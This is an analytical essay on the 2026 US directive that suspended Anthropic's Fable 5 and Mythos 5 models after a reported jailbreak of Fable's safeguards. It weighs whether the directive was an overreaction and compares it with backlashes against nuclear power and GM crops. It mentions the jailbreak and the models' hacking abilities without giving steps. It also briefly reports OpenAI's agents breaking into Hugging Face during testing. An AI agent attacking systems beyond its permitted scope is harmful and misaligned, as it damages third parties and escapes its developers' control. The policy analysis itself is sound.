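*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday 11 June. Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the government called at 1pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, mentioning a national security threat but giving no details.

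The formal order arrived at 5:21pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Fable's users had lost access by about 10pm, while older Claude models kept working.

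#### The government's reasons

The letter to Anthropic didn't explain the threat, so the government's case comes mostly from later statements. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, gave the fullest account the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government then reluctantly issued the order. In this view, anyone could use Mythos's hacking abilities if Fable's safeguards failed. Other officials told Politico that the order was a last resort.

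The news site Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China had gained access. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the matter when they discussed the flaw in Fable.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said that CAISI, the department's testing unit, makes such assessments. No other department had reviewed the order, and Kessler said the law didn't require them to. His explanation fits poorly with Anthropic's account, in which CAISI had concluded by the end of June that both Fable's original safeguards and the new ones were extraordinarily strong.

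#### What security experts objected to

About 100 security professionals, some from Google and Nvidia, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Their main argument was that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, for example, could review code in much the same way. Anthropic later tested the one exploit in Amazon's report on eight other models, and all of them, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it.

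Moussouris argued that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software. She had seen a similar mistake in export rules. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement between countries on controlling sensitive exports, added "intrusion software" to its list. The wording was so broad that it also covered people who reported flaws or responded to attacks, and negotiators spent years winning exemptions for them.

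Others objected to the choice of legal tool. Helen Toner pointed out in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) that the order shut out allied governments just when they were supposed to be using the models for defence. The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). *The Once and Future Fable 4* notes that the US government's own National Security Agency lost access to Mythos too.

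#### The reversal

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved American organisations, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls completely. Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on rules for future models. The government's fears had not gone away, since the CIA's director compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons on the day the controls ended.

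### Whether the directive was an overreaction

On the public record, the order to shut off Fable was probably an overreaction. The government should have counted only the damage that attackers could do with Fable but not with another model. If GPT-5.5 gives attackers the same help, shutting off Fable prevents almost no damage, and even an order with small downsides would do more harm than good. Anthropic said on the day of the order that it had compared Fable with GPT-5.5 on this, so officials could have taken the point seriously at the time.

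The order also didn't match the danger very well. An American criminal could have used Amazon's technique as easily as a foreign criminal. Under the order, though, a Dutch engineer defending a power company could not have used Fable. Including Mythos 5 is especially hard to explain, because the reported flaw was in Fable's safeguards and only vetted partners had Mythos.

A better argument for the order than the flaw itself is that a company which has missed one way around its safeguards may have missed others. Anthropic had also said publicly that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. If officials also had good evidence of Chinese access, a short suspension could have been reasonable. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department for its evidence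 and the standard it had applied (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Unless the department has convincing secret evidence, the order fails the test.

A narrower response was available. Anthropic needed less than three weeks to train and release the filter that satisfied the government, and in the meantime it could have blocked far more cybersecurity work while keeping Fable available to everyone else. Sacks says Amodei turned down the chance to fix the problem voluntarily, while Anthropic says the government demanded a withdrawal within 90 minutes and wouldn't say why. If Sacks is right, Anthropic shares the blame for how broad the order was, but that doesn't strengthen the evidence for a serious threat.

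The harm is also hard to estimate, and nobody has published a figure. Direct losses ended after 19 days, but foreign governments may distrust American suppliers for much longer. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. By August, Britain's government was studying how losing access to frontier models would affect the British economy. The episode also gave foreign buyers another reason to consider open models.

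CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* is more sympathetic to officials. William Reinsch, who wrote it and once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, thinks both strict and loose controls do damage. Strict controls have repeatedly encouraged other countries to develop substitutes for products such as night-vision equipment and commercial satellites, while loose ones let American technology reach hostile governments. Reinsch sees no clearly better choice. That is a good reason to forgive officials a difficult decision, but it does little to excuse making one without publishing an explanation.

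### Whether the release or Anthropic's warnings caused it

The directive doesn't fit the four premises well. Fable had been on sale for three days, no reported attack had used it, and public pressure doesn't appear in accounts of the decision. Officials acted on a private warning about something that might happen. Fast release may provoke governments, but in this case it did so without a disaster or public anger.

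Sacks blamed Anthropic's publicity, arguing that the company had promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon and had asked for regulation, so it could hardly object when the government took it at its word. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group that opposed the order, agreed that Anthropic had contributed to public anxiety. The government was already nervous before Fable came out. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described officials in May reconsidering their relaxed view of AI risk because of a new frontier model.

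The order came when a model with Mythos's reputation went on general sale. Two comparisons suggest that neither the release nor the warnings would have been enough alone to prompt it. GPT-5.5 had been on general sale since April and could do what Amazon's report described, but OpenAI received no such order. An official told Axios that other models didn't reach Mythos's level. Anthropic had been warning about Mythos since April, but the government didn't suspend it while only selected partners could use it.

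Some of that reputation was deserved. Mythos was the first model to complete both simulated networks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability. If Anthropic had kept quiet and officials had learned this from someone else, they might have reacted even more strongly. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders two days before the order. That was quite different from what the company got. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law.

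Politics may have mattered too. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Claude. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on the company or extreme caution about national security. One unnamed source told Axios that the White House resented Anthropic's choice of Moussouris as its outside expert because it saw her as a "radical Democrat". Sacks denied that the order was linked to the earlier dispute. Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which suggests that the fear of new models was real, although Anthropic had received an order rather than a request.

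### Other responses in 2026

Some of the year's most drastic responses to AI were only proposals. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The bill, which Congress hasn't passed, would outlaw superintelligent systems and those with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Public Citizen and other non-profits asked a San Francisco court in November to stop the leading companies from developing more advanced models.

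If either succeeded, the cost to the economy could be enormous. The cost alone wouldn't make either an overreaction, since the people behind both fear a catastrophe for humanity. Someone who puts the chance of that at 10% will accept a far more expensive response than someone who puts it at one in a million.

The rules states adopted were much milder. Graylin and Rosenwasser list laws in California, Ohio, Utah and Florida about who pays for data centres' electricity, and pauses in tax incentives for data centres in Illinois and Ohio. New York's legislature went further on 4 June and passed a bill for the first statewide moratorium on data centres, but it was still unsigned at the start of July.

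| Response | Status | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | In force for 18 days | A public release and the reputation of Mythos |
| State rules on data-centre costs | Enacted in several states | Electricity bills |
| New York's data-centre moratorium | Passed, unsigned on 1 July | Local effects of data centres |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed | Fear of future systems |
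| Public Citizen's lawsuit | Filed | Fear of future systems, citing AI leaders' own warnings |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Filed | An incident inside a lab |

Most of these responses would probably have happened even if the labs had released their models more slowly. A lab needs data centres even to train a model it never sells, though wider use increases the number it needs. The proposed ban would cover models that no customer has ever used.

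California is suing OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI also responded to the incident, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August (Kahn, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, 2026). A model that causes harm during testing can provoke a backlash even if it is kept from customers.

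Polls show widespread public concern about AI that politicians could act on. In an AP-NORC survey from October, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found 73% at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But respondents who said "too fast" could have been thinking of new data centres, chatbots in schools or secret models. These answers don't show whether people would be less concerned if a lab released its models later.

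Kahn also covers an argument over who is to blame for the public's mood. The investor Gavin Baker accused Amodei of turning people against AI by talking about its dangers, and blamed this for local opposition to data centres. Amodei replied that the industry faced "a crisis of trust" and had not yet delivered on its big promises, such as curing cancer. Both could be right, but neither offered evidence that separates the effect of warnings from that of people's own experience.

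### What two older technologies suggest

#### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, American utilities rapidly ordered reactors and moved to much larger designs. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, and President Carter's commission, led by John Kemeny, concluded that any extra cancer cases would be too few to detect. But regulators stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and demanded expensive changes, and American utilities didn't order another reactor for roughly three decades.

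Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, found that American reactors under construction during the Three Mile Island accident typically cost nearly three times as much as earlier ones and took more than twice as long to build. Severnini (2017) studied two nuclear plants in the Tennessee Valley that shut down in 1985, when regulators were paying closer attention to safety. Coal plants replaced their output, and babies weighed about 5% less at birth in the places where pollution rose most.

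These findings support the claim that the response to an accident can do more damage than the accident itself. But Hultman and Koomey (2013) argue in *Three Mile Island* that the nuclear industry's decline began before the accident, when costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities expected. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that safety rules explain only part of the increase in reactor costs, and that poor productivity on building sites also contributed.

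The stricter approach also had benefits. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees credits safer plants to a body that the industry founded within a year of the accident to inspect its own members. Some of the reaction was therefore proportionate, and historians can't easily separate that part from the overreaction.

#### Europe's pause on genetically modified crops

American farmers began planting genetically modified (GM) soybeans widely in 1996, and shipments reached Europe that autumn mixed with ordinary beans. European shoppers couldn't tell which food contained GM soybeans. From 1998 to 2004, the European Union approved no new GM crops. A World Trade Organization panel later ruled that the pause had caused undue delay.

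GM food had caused no visible harm before the pause. But Europeans had recently seen British ministers insist that beef was safe, then admit in 1996 that mad cow disease had probably infected people. David Vogel, in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), argues that failures like this one made European voters and politicians more cautious about other risks. If he is right, a technology can face a backlash because officials gave false assurances about something unrelated.

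Researchers disagree about how much harm the pause did. Klümper and Qaim (2014) combined 147 studies and found that GM crops raised yields by 22% and cut pesticide use by 37% on average, with the largest gains in poorer countries. Robert Paarlberg argues in *Starved for Science* (2008) that European attitudes discouraged African governments from approving crops that their farmers needed. However, the US National Academies (2016) found no sign that GM crops had made American yields grow faster, so European farmers may have lost less than enthusiasts claim. The same report found no greater risk to health from GM food than from other food, which weakens the case for the pause.

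Both technologies spread quickly before the backlash, which fits the argument that fast diffusion provokes overreaction. But people remember them because the backlash was so large. A fair test would also include technologies that spread just as fast but met little resistance, such as mobile phones.

### Whether withholding makes the shock larger

OpenAI has long argued that releasing models gradually, which it calls iterative deployment, is safer than withholding them. Its essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) says that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write rules. On this view, withholding models delays the shock and makes it larger, because people eventually face several years of progress at once.

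Whether gradual release reduces disruption depends on how disruption grows with the size of each step. If it grows with the square of the step, four steps of size 1 cause 4 units of disruption in total, while a single step of size 4 causes 16. If it grows in proportion to the step, the total is the same either way, though people still have less time to prepare for a single large step. Gradual release also fails if the next step is dangerous on its own. For example, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous if the public has already used a slightly weaker one.

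The restrictions of 2026 mostly didn't interrupt this process. Customers could use strong older models while they waited for Mythos-class ones, so they had already used capable AI before Fable. The unreleased models that worried staff in November are a better example of a growing shock, because outsiders can't experiment with them and a lab could one day release several generations of progress at once.

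Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that if a lab hides its most advanced AI, too few experts can check whether it is safe, and a handful of people gain enormous power. In *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote with four co-authors, a leak reveals a dangerous secret model and the public reacts furiously. A scenario isn't evidence, but the anger over Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable suggests that secrecy can do more political damage than the restriction itself.

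A lab can withhold a model without hiding it. It can publish test results, report accidents and let outside experts examine the model. Anthropic disclosed Model 2's existence this way, though customers still could not try it.

Governments can make this openness risky for a lab. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned after the June directive that labs might tell officials less about future models. Anthropic had described Mythos's dangers in detail, and Sacks used those descriptions against the company. Another lab might decide it's safer to say nothing, and the public would then learn about the next dangerous model from a leak or an accident.

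### Whether governments usually react too little

Many people who study regulation think governments are more likely to do too little. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who opposed the June controls, worry less about over-regulation in the United States than about the trillion dollars a year that companies may soon spend on AI infrastructure without enough revenue to support it. They also note that China requires a security assessment before any public launch, and developers there had registered more than 700 models by the end of 2025.

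Lobbying pushes governments to do less. According to Chatham House, lobbying reportedly cut the time the June executive order gave officials with a new model from 90 days to 30. The agency behind the directive wasn't generally hasty either. S&P Global cites a finding that the agency had added no company to its export blacklist since October 2025, its longest gap since 2008.

Hansen and Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment for the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013). They judged that in only four had governments clearly regulated a danger that wasn't real. In most of the others, the danger was real, scientists were still unsure, or governments hadn't regulated it. The same project describes decades of delay over asbestos and leaded petrol. The review is good evidence that critics call warnings false alarms too readily.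 It doesn't show how often governments overreact, because a rule can address a real danger and still cost more than it saves.

A sensible policy will also produce many responses that look foolish afterwards. Suppose officials receive ten warnings and can't tell which one is real. Acting on a warning costs $1 billion and prevents any harm, while ignoring the real one costs $50 billion. Acting on all ten therefore costs $40 billion less than ignoring them all, but critics can then point to nine false alarms.

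But this works only if each response prevents the harm. An order that removes one model costs $1 billion and prevents very little if attackers can use several others for the same job, even when the warning is real. Officials who expect to respond too weakly to AI therefore have good reason to arrange in advance for tests they can run within a day and powers to restrict a single dangerous function, so that they don't have to choose between doing nothing and shutting off a whole model.
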